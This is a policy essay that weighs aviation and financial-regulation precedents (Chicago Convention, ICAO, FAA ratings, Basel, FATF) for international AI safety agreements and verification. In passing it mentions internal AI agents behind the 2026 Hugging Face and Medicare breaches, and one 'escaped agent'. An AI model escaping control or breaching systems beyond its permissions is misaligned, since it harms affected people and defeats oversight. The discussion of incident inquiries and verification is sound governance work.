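Governments had a commercial reason to agree on aviation safety. In November 1944, delegations from 52 countries met in Chicago to plan civil aviation after the Second World War. Many wanted airlines of their own that could fly abroad, which required other countries' permission to land. Common safety rules became a condition of that permission. Trager and colleagues borrow this bargain in their plan to certify countries' regulation of AI.

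### What the Chicago Convention settled

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (reprinted by the UK Foreign Office, 1953) recognizes each state's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory (Article 1). Airlines need a country's permission to run scheduled services into it (Article 6). The treaty covers only civil aircraft, so states could join without opening their air forces to foreigners. For their military, police and customs aircraft, governments promised only to have regard for the safety of civil flights.

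Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, if Brazil has certified an aircraft as airworthy and licensed its crew, France must accept those certificates and licenses, provided that Brazil's requirements are at least as strict as the international minimum. Without this rule, an airline that flies to thirty foreign countries might have to prove the same aircraft safe thirty times.

The delegates left most of the minimum standards to a new body, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now maintains them in 19 annexes to the treaty. David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain the procedure in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies for AI policy. Expert panels draft a standard, and ICAO's Council of 36 elected states adopts it by a two-thirds majority. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all members disapproves within three months,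 so a few reluctant governments can't block it.

States can opt out of a standard, however. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that finds a standard impracticable, or prefers a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the other states. An aircraft or pilot that falls short of a standard must have the shortfall noted on the certificate or licence, and may then fly abroad only with the permission of each country entered. Deviating is lawful, but an airline can lose routes as a result. An AI agreement could use the same approach. A country without the staff to test models for biological risks could admit this, and other countries could decide whether to accept its models. No country would have to leave the agreement or lie about compliance.

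### What the delegates left out

The conference failed to settle who could carry paying passengers where, the question many delegates cared about most. ICAO's history of the conference sums up the dispute as American "freedom in the air" against British "order in the air". American airlines were still flying, while nearly all European ones had stopped or were running a minimal service, so open competition would have favoured the Americans. By 20 November the talks were deadlocked, and telegrams between Roosevelt and Churchill did not change that. Time magazine described the mood at the close as frustration.

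The delegates moved the contested issues into separate documents. One agreement let airlines fly over other members' territory and land to refuel. A second added three commercial rights, including the "fifth freedom", which allows an airline to pick up passengers in one foreign country and carry them on to another. The conference also recommended a standard form for bilateral deals. The second agreement never became the general way to exchange commercial rights. The United States withdrew from it in July 1946, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Chicago Air Agreement* (1946), and turned to negotiating with one country at a time.

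The most important of these bilateral agreements was between the United States and Britain. Their negotiators met in Bermuda on 15 January 1946 to settle how far governments should control fares, capacity, the number of flights and fifth-freedom traffic. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the main part of the American draft followed the Chicago form and that nobody expected much discussion of it. The disputed routes and rights were put in an annex. Within eleven days a committee had essentially agreed on fares and traffic, and the governments signed on 11 February. They agreed not to control the number of flights, or fifth-freedom traffic on main routes operated primarily for through service, but to set up machinery to prevent price wars.

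President Truman welcomed the Bermuda agreement between Britain and the United States as proof that countries could solve hard problems in specialised technical areas separately from wider financial and trade negotiations (Truman Library, 1946). The separation was less complete than he suggested, since Britain was waiting for Congress to approve a large American loan. The agreement also did not bind either country in its deals with others. Britain soon signed an agreement with Argentina that limited flights and split the traffic equally, and Time reported that this encouraged Mexico and India to hold out for concessions from Washington.

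Roosevelt and Churchill considered the Chicago Convention a failure because it did not settle routes and market shares. Eighty years later, nearly every state belongs to it, while traffic rights still depend on many separate bilateral deals with restrictions on foreign ownership of airlines. Leaving out these commercial questions allowed countries to agree on safety rules. The United States and China could similarly leave chip exports out of an agreement on AI accidents. But aviation safety rules had little effect on who won the most passengers, whereas limits on AI development could decide who leads. The precedent therefore supports separate agreements on incident reports or test methods much better than separate agreements on development limits.

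The safety rules rest on a multilateral treaty, the Chicago Convention, which has binding duties, a permanent organisation and now 193 members, so aviation is not an example of states managing without a treaty. The convention was narrow, since it did not restrict how many aircraft a country could build or how capable they could be. It also followed an earlier treaty, the Paris Convention of 1919, which had 33 member states.

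The Soviet Union recalled its delegation on the way to the Chicago conference, officially because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland were attending, and the conference left a council seat empty for it. It joined only in November 1970, as the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1971) records. By then it had made a separate air agreement with the United States, in 1966, and the two countries had opened direct flights two years later. The People's Republic of China began to take part in ICAO in 1974. The rules could spread without these countries because most international flying took place elsewhere. An AI regime that went without either the United States or China for a quarter of a century would miss a large share of the frontier models it was meant to cover.

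### Finding out why an aircraft crashed

Accident investigation is the part of the system that people most often recommend for AI. Under Article 26, the country where a foreign aircraft crashes holds an inquiry if the crash kills or seriously injures anyone or suggests a serious technical defect. The country where the aircraft is registered may send observers and receives the report.

Annex 13, ICAO's standard on investigations, sets out how countries investigate accidents. The country where the accident happened notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and built, and each may appoint a representative to the investigation. The investigators recover the flight recorders, whose design ICAO has also standardised. They send out a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within twelve months if possible, with recommendations to whoever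 can prevent a repetition. The sole purpose of the investigation is prevention, and courts and prosecutors must pursue the people responsible in separate proceedings. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times for its article *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* that this learning culture is particularly relevant to AI.

States cooperate on air crash investigations because each needs something from the other. The country where the wreckage lies needs the manufacturer's engineers to help interpret it, and the manufacturer's country needs to know whether other aircraft of the same type have the same fault.

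This fails when a government itself is to blame. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet commanders had mistaken the airliner for a spy plane. Although the Soviet Union had belonged to ICAO for almost 13 years, it recovered the flight recorders and kept them secret. ICAO's investigators could use them only after the Soviet state had collapsed, and concluded that the crew had probably flown off course by leaving the autopilot in the wrong mode. An AI incident channel is supposed to prevent the same kind of mistake.

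Today's rivals, the United States and China, have cooperated better on crash investigations, though only partly. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in March 2022 with 132 people on board, China let American investigators into the country, and a US government laboratory helped recover data from the flight recorders. But three years later, China had still not published a final report.

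Air-crash inquiries would be harder to copy for AI because the evidence may be held outside the country that was harmed. If the Medicare breach had been an air crash, Australia would have run the inquiry and the United States would have sent observers. But wreckage and flight recorders normally end up where the accident happened, while OpenAI held most of the records of what the agent did. A no-blame inquiry into an escaped agent would therefore need rules that require developers to keep logs the agent can't alter and give the injured country access to them.

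### Auditing governments

ICAO has no power to enforce its standards, and for about half a century it did not regularly check whether members followed them. In 1999 it began auditing every member. Its auditors examine each state's aviation law and regulations, publish their reports and flag any significant safety concern. They leave the inspection of airlines and airports to the national regulator.

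A published ICAO audit can lead other countries to impose restrictions that ICAO cannot impose itself. In 2015 ICAO flagged Thailand because its regulator had not properly checked the airlines it licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and Thailand overhauled its regulator and re-examined its airlines' licences. ICAO removed the flag in October 2017.

### Losing the right to expand

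Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own assessments, which rate countries rather than airlines. A country is rated Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and Category 2 if it does not.

In May 2021 the FAA put Mexico in Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add any, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. Heffernan and Schwartz point out that the rating matters because the United States is the world's largest air market. The FAA also provided experts to help Mexico's regulator, and restored Category 1 in September 2023. The FAA thus combined a penalty with the practical help that Chayes and Chayes recommend, and one case can't show which did more to restore the rating.

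Thailand's experience with the same rating shows that the pressure a downgrade creates depends heavily on the market at stake. The FAA downgraded Thailand in December 2015 and did not restore Category 1 until April 2025, although ICAO had been satisfied since 2017. Thai Airways had already ended its flights to Los Angeles, so the downgrade threatened little of Thailand's existing business. The Asian routes that Thailand's neighbours restricted in 2015 were worth far more.

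The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. In June 2025 it included 169 airlines, 142 of them from 17 countries whose regulators the EU considered inadequate and 22 from Russia. Airlines from the Democratic Republic of the Congo were on the first list and were still there in 2025. They had little business in Europe to lose, and a ban gives their government no money to hire inspectors. These figures don't measure how many other governments improved their oversight early because they feared a ban, which may be the larger effect.

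### Whether passengers became safer

Flying has become much safer since the 1960s. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT put the worldwide risk of death at one per 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly a 39-fold improvement. Single years are less informative. ICAO's accident count rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, but that is little evidence that aviation rules got worse.

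It is impossible to say how much of the long decline the convention caused, because there is no comparable world without it. Jet engines also became more reliable, and pilots got simulators and better forecasts. ICAO contributed to some of the technology by setting common standards for collision warnings and flight recorders. Barnett and Reig Torra also found that the risk in 2018–2022 was about 36 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest. Nearly all of these countries belong to ICAO, so signing the treaty does little without a competent national regulator.

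### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under mutual recognition, one regulator's mistake can endanger passengers in other countries. In October 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed the following March, killing 157. In both cases, software that Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading.

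The two aircraft were registered in Indonesia and Ethiopia, but both countries' regulators had relied on the FAA's judgement that the design was safe. Larger regulators did much the same. The agreement between the United States and the EU treats their rules as compatible enough for each side to accept the other's approvals. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA about the software.

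ICAO could not ground the 737 MAX, because only states can do that. China's regulator grounded it first, on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. That same day, the FAA told airlines that the aircraft was still airworthy. The EU grounded it on 12 March, and the FAA followed on 13 March. The FAA then invited nine foreign regulators, including China's, to help review how it had approved the flight controls. Trust returned slowly, with the EU clearing the aircraft about ten weeks after the FAA, following its own review, and Chinese airlines resuming passenger flights only in January 2023.

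Accepting foreign safety certificates arguably made regulators less careful. But each country could still stop accepting them overnight, and China could do so without breaking an agreement. Rival countries that accept each other's AI certificates would need even more of this freedom than countries had in aviation in 2018. If an American regulator relied on OpenAI's staff to test OpenAI's models, a Chinese official who accepted the regulator's certificate would in effect be trusting OpenAI.

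### Models do not have to land

Aviation rules are easier to enforce than AI rules because an airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can check its papers and ground it, while a person can use an AI model over a network from another continent. Trager and colleagues note that many models are available online, that some have openly published versions, and that thieves may copy the rest. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training one. A government could still bar an uncertified model from its cloud providers, banks and public contracts, which would hurt a company that sells access, but it could do little about an open-weight model that its citizens had already downloaded.

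The threat of losing market access is even weaker between the United States and China, because they have already closed much of the market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so Beijing cannot threaten to shut them out. Market access would be a stronger incentive in Europe or Southeast Asia, where companies from both countries want customers. If enough governments there required the same certificate, American and Chinese developers would have a reason to earn it, even if Washington and Beijing never recognised each other's certificates.

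Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said on 17 September 2026 that AI may eventually need a safety regime similar to civil aviation's to foster trust. She added that more research and testing were needed, but that Singapore should start building safeguards now. Singapore has begun by announcing a programme in 2026 to accredit private companies that test AI systems, as reported in GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). Dennis Yap, who runs a Singaporean AI start-up, told The Straits Times that the country has credibility with both Washington and Beijing and could become the neutral place where the world gets its AI checked. He also wanted the largest developers to carry the heaviest duties, much as airliners face stricter rules than radio-controlled planes.

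Alan Tan, an aviation lawyer at the National University of Singapore, was more cautious. He said that nobody disputes that aircraft need rigorous safety rules, but that there is little agreement on how much priority safety should have in AI. He would start with the United States and China and bring other countries in later through a UN-sponsored treaty and an agency like ICAO. The Chicago Convention followed almost the reverse order, since its rules were in place long before the Soviet Union accepted them.

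Even with Tan's sequence, an aviation-style regime would apply mainly when a developer wants to sell a model abroad. A certificate for foreign sale would not have covered the internal OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches. Aviation regulators handle the equivalent problem by requiring special permission for test flights and restricting where prototypes may fly. An AI regulator would need similar authority over models still in training. Each country would have to exercise that authority at home, and other states couldn't use access to their markets to check that it did.

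## Financial precedents: standards without treaties, backed by peer review and markets

Finance has no treaty equivalent to the Chicago Convention. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for how much capital banks must hold, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does the same for measures against money laundering and terrorist financing. Neither can legally bind a government, yet most governments have adopted at least part of what they recommend. The United States, China and Russia have all been members of both. Microsoft suggests that formal treaties were easier to agree just after the Second World War than they are today, when governments coordinate through a network of formal and informal bodies.

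### Herstatt and the problem of moving first

At 16:30 on 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies. It was 10:30 in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutsche marks that day and never received the dollars they were due in New York. The New York interbank market came to a standstill and other institutions nearly collapsed, according to *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany* by Citéco, the Paris museum of economics. At the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee. It first met in February 1975, according to *History of the Basel Committee* by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee.

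Weak bank supervision in one country could hurt banks elsewhere. The obvious remedy was to require more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. But capital is expensive, so a country that required more of it would put its banks at a disadvantage against foreign ones. Each regulator therefore had a reason to wait for the others to act first, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

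Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, notes that methods of measuring capital also varied considerably between countries when the committee first compared them. Reported ratios could depend more on how capital was defined than on how much banks held. British banks' published capital ratio rose to 7.4 percent in 1969, mostly because they disclosed previously hidden reserves. A common limit on AI based on perplexity would face the same difficulty.

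### The deal that brought in Japan

The Latin American debt crisis of 1982 drew attention to banks that had lent heavily to governments while holding too little capital against the loans, as BIS's *History* recounts. In 1983 the US Congress told American regulators to strengthen capital requirements and to press other countries to do the same. Talks in the Basel Committee moved slowly, and in January 1987 American and British regulators announced a common standard. Foreign banks, which could hardly do without New York and London, now faced the prospect of having to meet that standard to operate or expand there. Japan reached an understanding with the two countries that autumn, and the whole committee agreed on the Basel Capital Accord in July 1988.

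The accord required internationally active banks to meet a minimum ratio by the end of 1992:

$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\sum_i w_i A_i} \ge 0.08.$$

Here $A_i$ is the amount a bank has lent in category $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight for how risky that category is. Loans to the governments of rich countries had a weight of 0, home mortgages 0.5 and ordinary company loans 1. A bank that had lent $100 million in each category therefore needed no capital for the first, $4 million for the second and $8 million for the third. Every country in the Group of Ten had adopted the accord by 1993, and more than a hundred countries eventually did.

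Scholars disagree about whose interests the accord served. Ethan Kapstein explained it mainly as a response to a shared danger, though American and British power helped overcome other countries' reluctance. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters who resented rescuing banks without putting American banks at a disadvantage, so they sought to impose the same costs on foreign competitors. Much of the burden would fall on Japanese banks, which held little capital and made more than a third of the world's international bank loans.

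The outcome fits this account only partly. Japan won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. John Wagster found in 1996 that Japanese banks' shareholders gained around the events that led to the accord, which is hard to reconcile with a large transfer away from them. However, the Tokyo stock market was booming, which makes such effects difficult to isolate. The concession later made the banks less safe, because Tokyo share prices collapsed from 1990 and part of the banks' capital disappeared just as their borrowers were getting into trouble.

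The two explanations are compatible, because a rule can make every country safer and still place most of the burden on a competitor. If American companies drafted a limit on AI development, Chinese officials might well suspect it of doing the same. The United States and Britain were close allies when they made the 1987 deal, so it isn't an example of rivals cooperating. But it shows that two governments that control the markets everyone else needs can agree on a standard and leave other countries little choice but to join. In AI, the pair with that kind of control would be the United States and China.

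### When large members fall behind

After the financial crisis of 2008, the committee agreed on Basel III, which required more capital and, for large banks, a minimum stock of assets that they could sell quickly. Members settled its final part in December 2017 and planned to apply it from January 2022, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. The European Union applied most of it in January 2025 but put off the rules on trading risk, and officials cited American delays as one reason. Britain moved its starting date to January 2027. American regulators proposed in July 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent. After the banks campaigned hard against this, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision offered in September 2024 to reduce the increase to 9 percent for the largest banks, but regulators adopted neither version.

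The Basel Committee has reviewed its members' rules since 2012, but the reviews did little to discipline the largest members. In 2014 its assessors rated the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant". The EU kept two of the main deviations, which favoured loans to small firms and derivatives sold to companies, but no major financial centre shut out EU banks.

Supporters of the Basel system can reply that large banks hold far more capital than they did before 2008, and that a late standard is better than none. This defence is reasonable for capital, which is useful at almost any level. Late adoption would do more harm to a limit on AI development, because a country that applied the limit three years late might already have crossed it.

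### How FATF examines a country

The G7 founded FATF in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It had 16 members, and in 1990 it published 40 recommendations for national laws, according to Zerden (2022), in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*. The recommendations included making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FATF also took on terrorist financing. It has only about 65 staff in Paris and some 40 members, but nine regional bodies extend its rules to more than 200 economies.

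FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, which each country undergoes about once a decade. Experts from other governments and international organisations first grade the country's laws against each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. They then visit the country to judge how well the system works, using 11 outcomes such as whether launderers go to prison. The country can contest the draft report before the full membership discusses it and FATF publishes the final version.

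A country with too many failing grades usually gets a year to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF puts it on the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring and agrees an action plan with its government. The country leaves the list once assessors visit and confirm that it has carried out the plan. The "black list" is for countries with the most serious failings. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on it in 2022, but FATF has called for countermeasures only against the other two. Countermeasures go beyond extra checks and restrict financial dealings.

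FATF's founders had not planned any of this. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) reports that members at first could not agree on a list of countries with good systems. They relied on peer review, and began threatening fellow members only when some, such as Austria and Turkey, flagrantly ignored the rules. Austria allowed anonymous savings accounts until FATF threatened in 2000 to suspend it, and then abolished them. In its first round of blacklisting, in 2000 and 2001, FATF named about two dozen places, but it soon stopped adding names, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) objected. The present system dates from 2010.

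An AI body could start the same way, with reviews and no penalties. But FATF took about two decades to get from its first recommendations to its present lists, and AI regulators may not have that long.

### How caution in banks becomes pressure on governments

The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that banks avoid grey-listed countries out of self-interest, even though FATF does not tell them to. Their home regulators fine them for handling dirty money. In a talk on her later book, Morse put such fines at close to $2 billion in 2021 and cited Standard Chartered, which paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. A bank in London can't easily tell an honest customer in Manila from a dishonest one, so it uses the customer's country as one measure of risk. If FATF has listed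 that country, the bank asks for more documents, takes longer over payments or ends the relationship.

This makes business more expensive for banks in the listed country. Those banks then lobby their own government for stricter regulation. The government can't negotiate an end to the pressure, since FATF never ordered the foreign banks to do anything. Zerden adds that the United States avoids some of the political damage of punishing countries itself, and that at least 18 of its official allies have appeared on the grey list.

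Morse tested the effect of listing by comparing how quickly countries passed strong laws against terrorist financing. In 2009, about 20 percent of the countries that FATF never listed had such a law, while none of the countries it later listed did. Five years after listing, almost all listed countries had one, compared with about 25 percent of unlisted countries over the same length of time. She estimates that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law. Some of them adopted one faster than Germany and Brazil did.

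These figures are impressive, but FATF listed the countries with the worst gaps, not a random sample, and its action plans often required the law that Morse counted. A listed government might have passed that law to escape embarrassment even if no bank had reacted. Her better evidence for the role of banks is that governments complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most to the economy.

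### How much a listing costs

If banks cause the pressure, a listing should reduce the money that flows into a country. Morse found that being listed cut a country's cross-border bank liabilities by about 15 percent. Case-Ruchala and Nance reran her analysis and found that missing data on control variables had left only 10 of the 47 listed countries in the sample. When they dropped the controls and used all 47, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They also found no effect on portfolio investment. Dropping controls can bias an estimate, but doing so in the original sample barely changed the result.

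In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) found a much larger effect. They estimate that capital inflows fall by 7.6 percent of GDP when FATF grey-lists a country. Because they measure flows against quarterly GDP, this would be about $1.9 billion in a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. They studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, leaving out China because of its size and other unusual characteristics. They chose their controls with lasso, a statistical method that selects the most relevant ones from a long list.

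The newest estimates are lower. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Inter-American Development Bank, 2026), Lagarda and Verastegui put the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same country. Banks may react while an evaluation is still under way, so Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden change on the announcement date and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The losses were concentrated in emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflow came back after a country left the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

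The effect may also have changed over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found mostly negative correlations between listing and economic indicators from 2008 to 2015, but some positive ones later. Since February 2016, FATF has grey-listed only countries that have committed to a reform plan, so investors may now see a listing as partly good news.

The evidence that governments change their laws is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much being listed harms them. They may act partly out of fear. Banks can buy detailed profiles of individual customers from specialist companies, which makes a crude list of countries less useful to them, but finance ministries still dread appearing on it. An AI body could rely on the same fear for a while, but if one government ignored the threat and suffered no harm, others would take it less seriously.

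### Laws on paper and costs for bystanders

FATF's own figures show that practice lags far behind the law. In a 2022 report on compliance, it found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed received a low or moderate rating for how well their banks and other businesses prevented money laundering and terrorist financing. Fifty-two percent had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9 percent were doing so effectively.

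This is the objection that Downs and colleagues raised about easy promises, here supported by figures. Defenders answer that laws have to come first, since a country will struggle to extradite someone for an act that is legal at home. FATF's new round of evaluations, which began in late 2025, also gives more weight to effectiveness. Morse points out that terrorist attacks became fewer and less deadly after countries adopted comprehensive laws, but concedes that worried governments may have taken other measures at the same time. Nobody has good data on how much money is laundered in total.

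The penalty is also only weakly connected to the harm. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) compared each listed country with a weighted average of similar countries. Blacklisting lowered GDP per person in a third of the sample, while news of a major laundering case did no damage at the national level. If AI buyers reacted the same way, a government would have more reason to improve its formal compliance than the safety of its laboratories.

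Another complaint is that a few rich countries make the rules under which many poor ones are penalized. Insight Threat Intel's *Greylisted and Red Flags* counts 87 countries that have been on the list. At the time of its analysis, only three of those listed, Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands, belonged to what it calls the Global North. FATF responded in 2024 by directing the listing process mainly at its own members, high-income countries and places with large financial sectors. Some countries have also gone from being listed to helping make the rules. Indonesia was on the early lists of 2010, and by February 2023 FATF was assessing it for membership and praising its legal framework, according to Politicsweb's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023).

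Banks that leave a whole country to avoid a few criminals also harm honest customers. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge more. For a time, no foreign bank was willing to serve Vanuatu or Nauru. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, a draft paper also by Morse, describes further harm to exporters, who often need a letter of credit, a bank's promise of payment, before a distant buyer will deal with them. FATF's defenders note that banks also withdrew because of Basel III and low profits. In 2025 FATF revised its standards to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers. The equivalent in AI would be a hospital in a poor country losing its diagnostic software because the national regulator had too few staff to pass a review.

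### Who could do the banks' job in AI

Shankar's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* suggests limiting access to advanced AI, or to the cloud services that run it, in countries where its use is risky. Shankar adds that the G7 would first need to agree much more closely on AI policy. Wagman's plan also depends on someone granting or withholding market access. Neither author explains why a company would give up that business.

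Banks leave a market when the expected fine exceeds the profit. A bank that earns $200,000 a year in a small country and sees a one in a thousand chance of a $1 billion fine would leave, because the expected fine is $1 million. A cloud provider that rents computers to a frontier laboratory for $10 billion a year would need to expect a fine of more than $10 billion before it dropped that client. Some of the largest providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI themselves or have invested in companies that do. They could plausibly refuse an obscure customer who wanted to run a dangerous model, but they are poorly placed to discipline their biggest clients.

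Chip suppliers have more leverage because there are few of them and a laboratory can't easily replace their products. But Washington already decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, so if Nvidia cut off a Chinese laboratory after a bad safety review, nobody in Beijing would believe that the company had made a cautious business decision. A FATF listing is effective partly because the bank in London makes its own decision.

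Insurers could charge more to developers that fail a review, as they do with American nuclear plants. But they have little data on AI losses for calculating premiums, and the worst accidents would cost more than any insurer could pay. A developer with enough cash might also go without insurance unless the law required it.

Large buyers look more promising. A bank, hospital group or government department could refuse to buy from any developer that failed a safety review, even if the model that failed was never sold. Such a rule could have put pressure on OpenAI over its internal agents in 2026. Regulators could strengthen it by holding buyers responsible for the suppliers they choose, much as they hold banks responsible for their customers. But only a handful of companies make the best models, and a buyer that has built its systems around one of them will be reluctant to switch.

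Buyers would also need a list that rates companies instead of countries. FATF rates countries because outsiders can't assess each country's many banks and millions of customers one by one. Frontier AI has few developers, nearly all of them in two countries, so company ratings would give buyers more information and would avoid penalizing careful developers for a careless one in the same country.

### Whether it would work on the United States or China

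FATF has put some substantial economies on its grey list. Turkey, a G20 member and NATO ally, spent almost three years on it from 2021, and the United Arab Emirates spent two years on it from 2022. FATF has been much gentler with the largest economies. The United States in 2016 and China in 2019 both received the lowest rating for effectiveness in identifying who really owns companies, China's from a team led by the IMF, but FATF put neither on the grey list.

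The US Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, and FATF raised its rating of the American rules in 2024. The following year the Treasury exempted domestic companies from the requirement. Peer review may have helped reformers in Washington, but it could not hold the government to the reform. A grey-listing would have posed little threat, because banks around the world need dollars and could not withdraw from the United States as they did from Vanuatu. China's size gives it similar protection.

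Russia is the closest test of how FATF treats a major power in a political conflict. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, FATF excluded Russia from its leadership and advisory roles, and in February 2023 it suspended Russia's membership. It still expected Russia to meet the standards, and Russia stayed in the regional body for Eurasia. Ukraine asked more than once for Russia to be put on the black list, but the members did not agree. Western governments cut off Russian banks through sanctions rather than through FATF. An AI review body could similarly lose one of its two most important members in a war or blockade over Taiwan, though the technical work might continue through a lesser forum, as it did with Russia.

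Market pressure is therefore unlikely to make the United States or China accept a standard that it does not want. If the two had already agreed on a standard, market pressure could help get third countries to comply. A government in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might be tempted to host training runs that the two powers had restricted at home, much as small financial centres once attracted money that larger ones had begun to scrutinise. Because such a country would depend on foreign chips, cloud companies and customers, it would have far more to lose from a bad review than either power.

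## Technical studies of what rivals can share and check

A bad review from a body like FATF would mean little unless its assessors could find out what a laboratory was doing. A promise between the United States and China would need similar checks, but each government would worry about what its rival learned from them. Technical researchers have studied which safety work rivals can do together and which facts about AI one country can check in another.

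### Which safety research rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues list four ways in which joint safety research could hurt a country. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, or advance a rival's more than the country's own. It could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, for example if a study of cyber risk needs details of the country's power grid. It could also let a rival do harm, such as by tampering with software that both sides will use. The paper also considers how much four areas of research carry these risks.

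They judge two areas easier for rivals to cooperate on. The first is verification research, which develops ways to confirm claims such as how much computing power a training run used. Confirming a number the developer already knows does little to improve the model. The two sides can also agree in advance on how much to reveal, as Open Skies Treaty members did when they restricted observation flights to sensors of a set resolution. Each side is more likely to trust a tool it helped build, and both can reduce the risk of tampering by publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws.

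Protocols, meaning agreed procedures and definitions, are the other area where cooperation is easier. Examples are a common definition of an AI incident, a standard for protecting model weights, and a threshold at which a model poses an unacceptable risk. Protocols reveal little because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. The main danger is that governments and companies will use standard-setting bodies to promote their own interests, as they have before.

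Infrastructure is harder to share because a computing cluster built for safety research can also train a dangerous model. Evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, are harder to share too. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, testers need techniques for getting the best performance out of it, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its own models. Telling a model to think step by step, for instance, makes it better at many tasks. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

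This ranking places incident notification and weight security among the easier areas for cooperation and an exchange of test methods among the harder ones. But Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in sharing general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which a network of government AI safety institutes has used in a pilot exercise. An exchange could start with such software and research on whether tests are reliable. Leaving out techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities would make the exchange safer but less useful, because tests that underestimate those abilities can miss dangers.

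The ranking is a judgement based on technical features and doesn't weigh the benefits of each area. It also concerns *research* on verification, which is much less sensitive than verification itself. American engineers could design a tamper-evident seal with Chinese colleagues long before either government let the other's inspectors attach one in a data centre. The United States set a precedent for this kind of sharing in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

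### Buildings, power and chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists four questions a state needs answered to check a limit on AI development. They are whether the other side produced its declared models in the way it says, whether those models have the required properties, whether it can account for all the computing in its known data centres, and whether it has any undeclared data centres. A verification system is only about as good as its weakest part, so a 90 percent chance of catching a false test result adds little if inspectors have only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret data centre.

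Large buildings are the easiest thing to observe. Without anyone's permission, intelligence agencies can photograph a data centre by satellite and detect its heat with infrared cameras, and they would probably notice a very large site months before it opened. With permission, officials could also read its electricity meters and see a change in consumption within a day. Neither method shows what the computers are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware measures and finds power monitoring ready only for coarse detection. No published study reports how often power monitoring would misidentify climate simulation as AI training. Small training runs are also hard to pick out because they use little power. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts during training.

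Inspectors on site can count machines and check seals without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this could begin immediately if states granted physical access. Granting access is difficult because inspectors may also learn about a site's hardware and security systems. In the Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from military equipment now so that later inspections would expose less.

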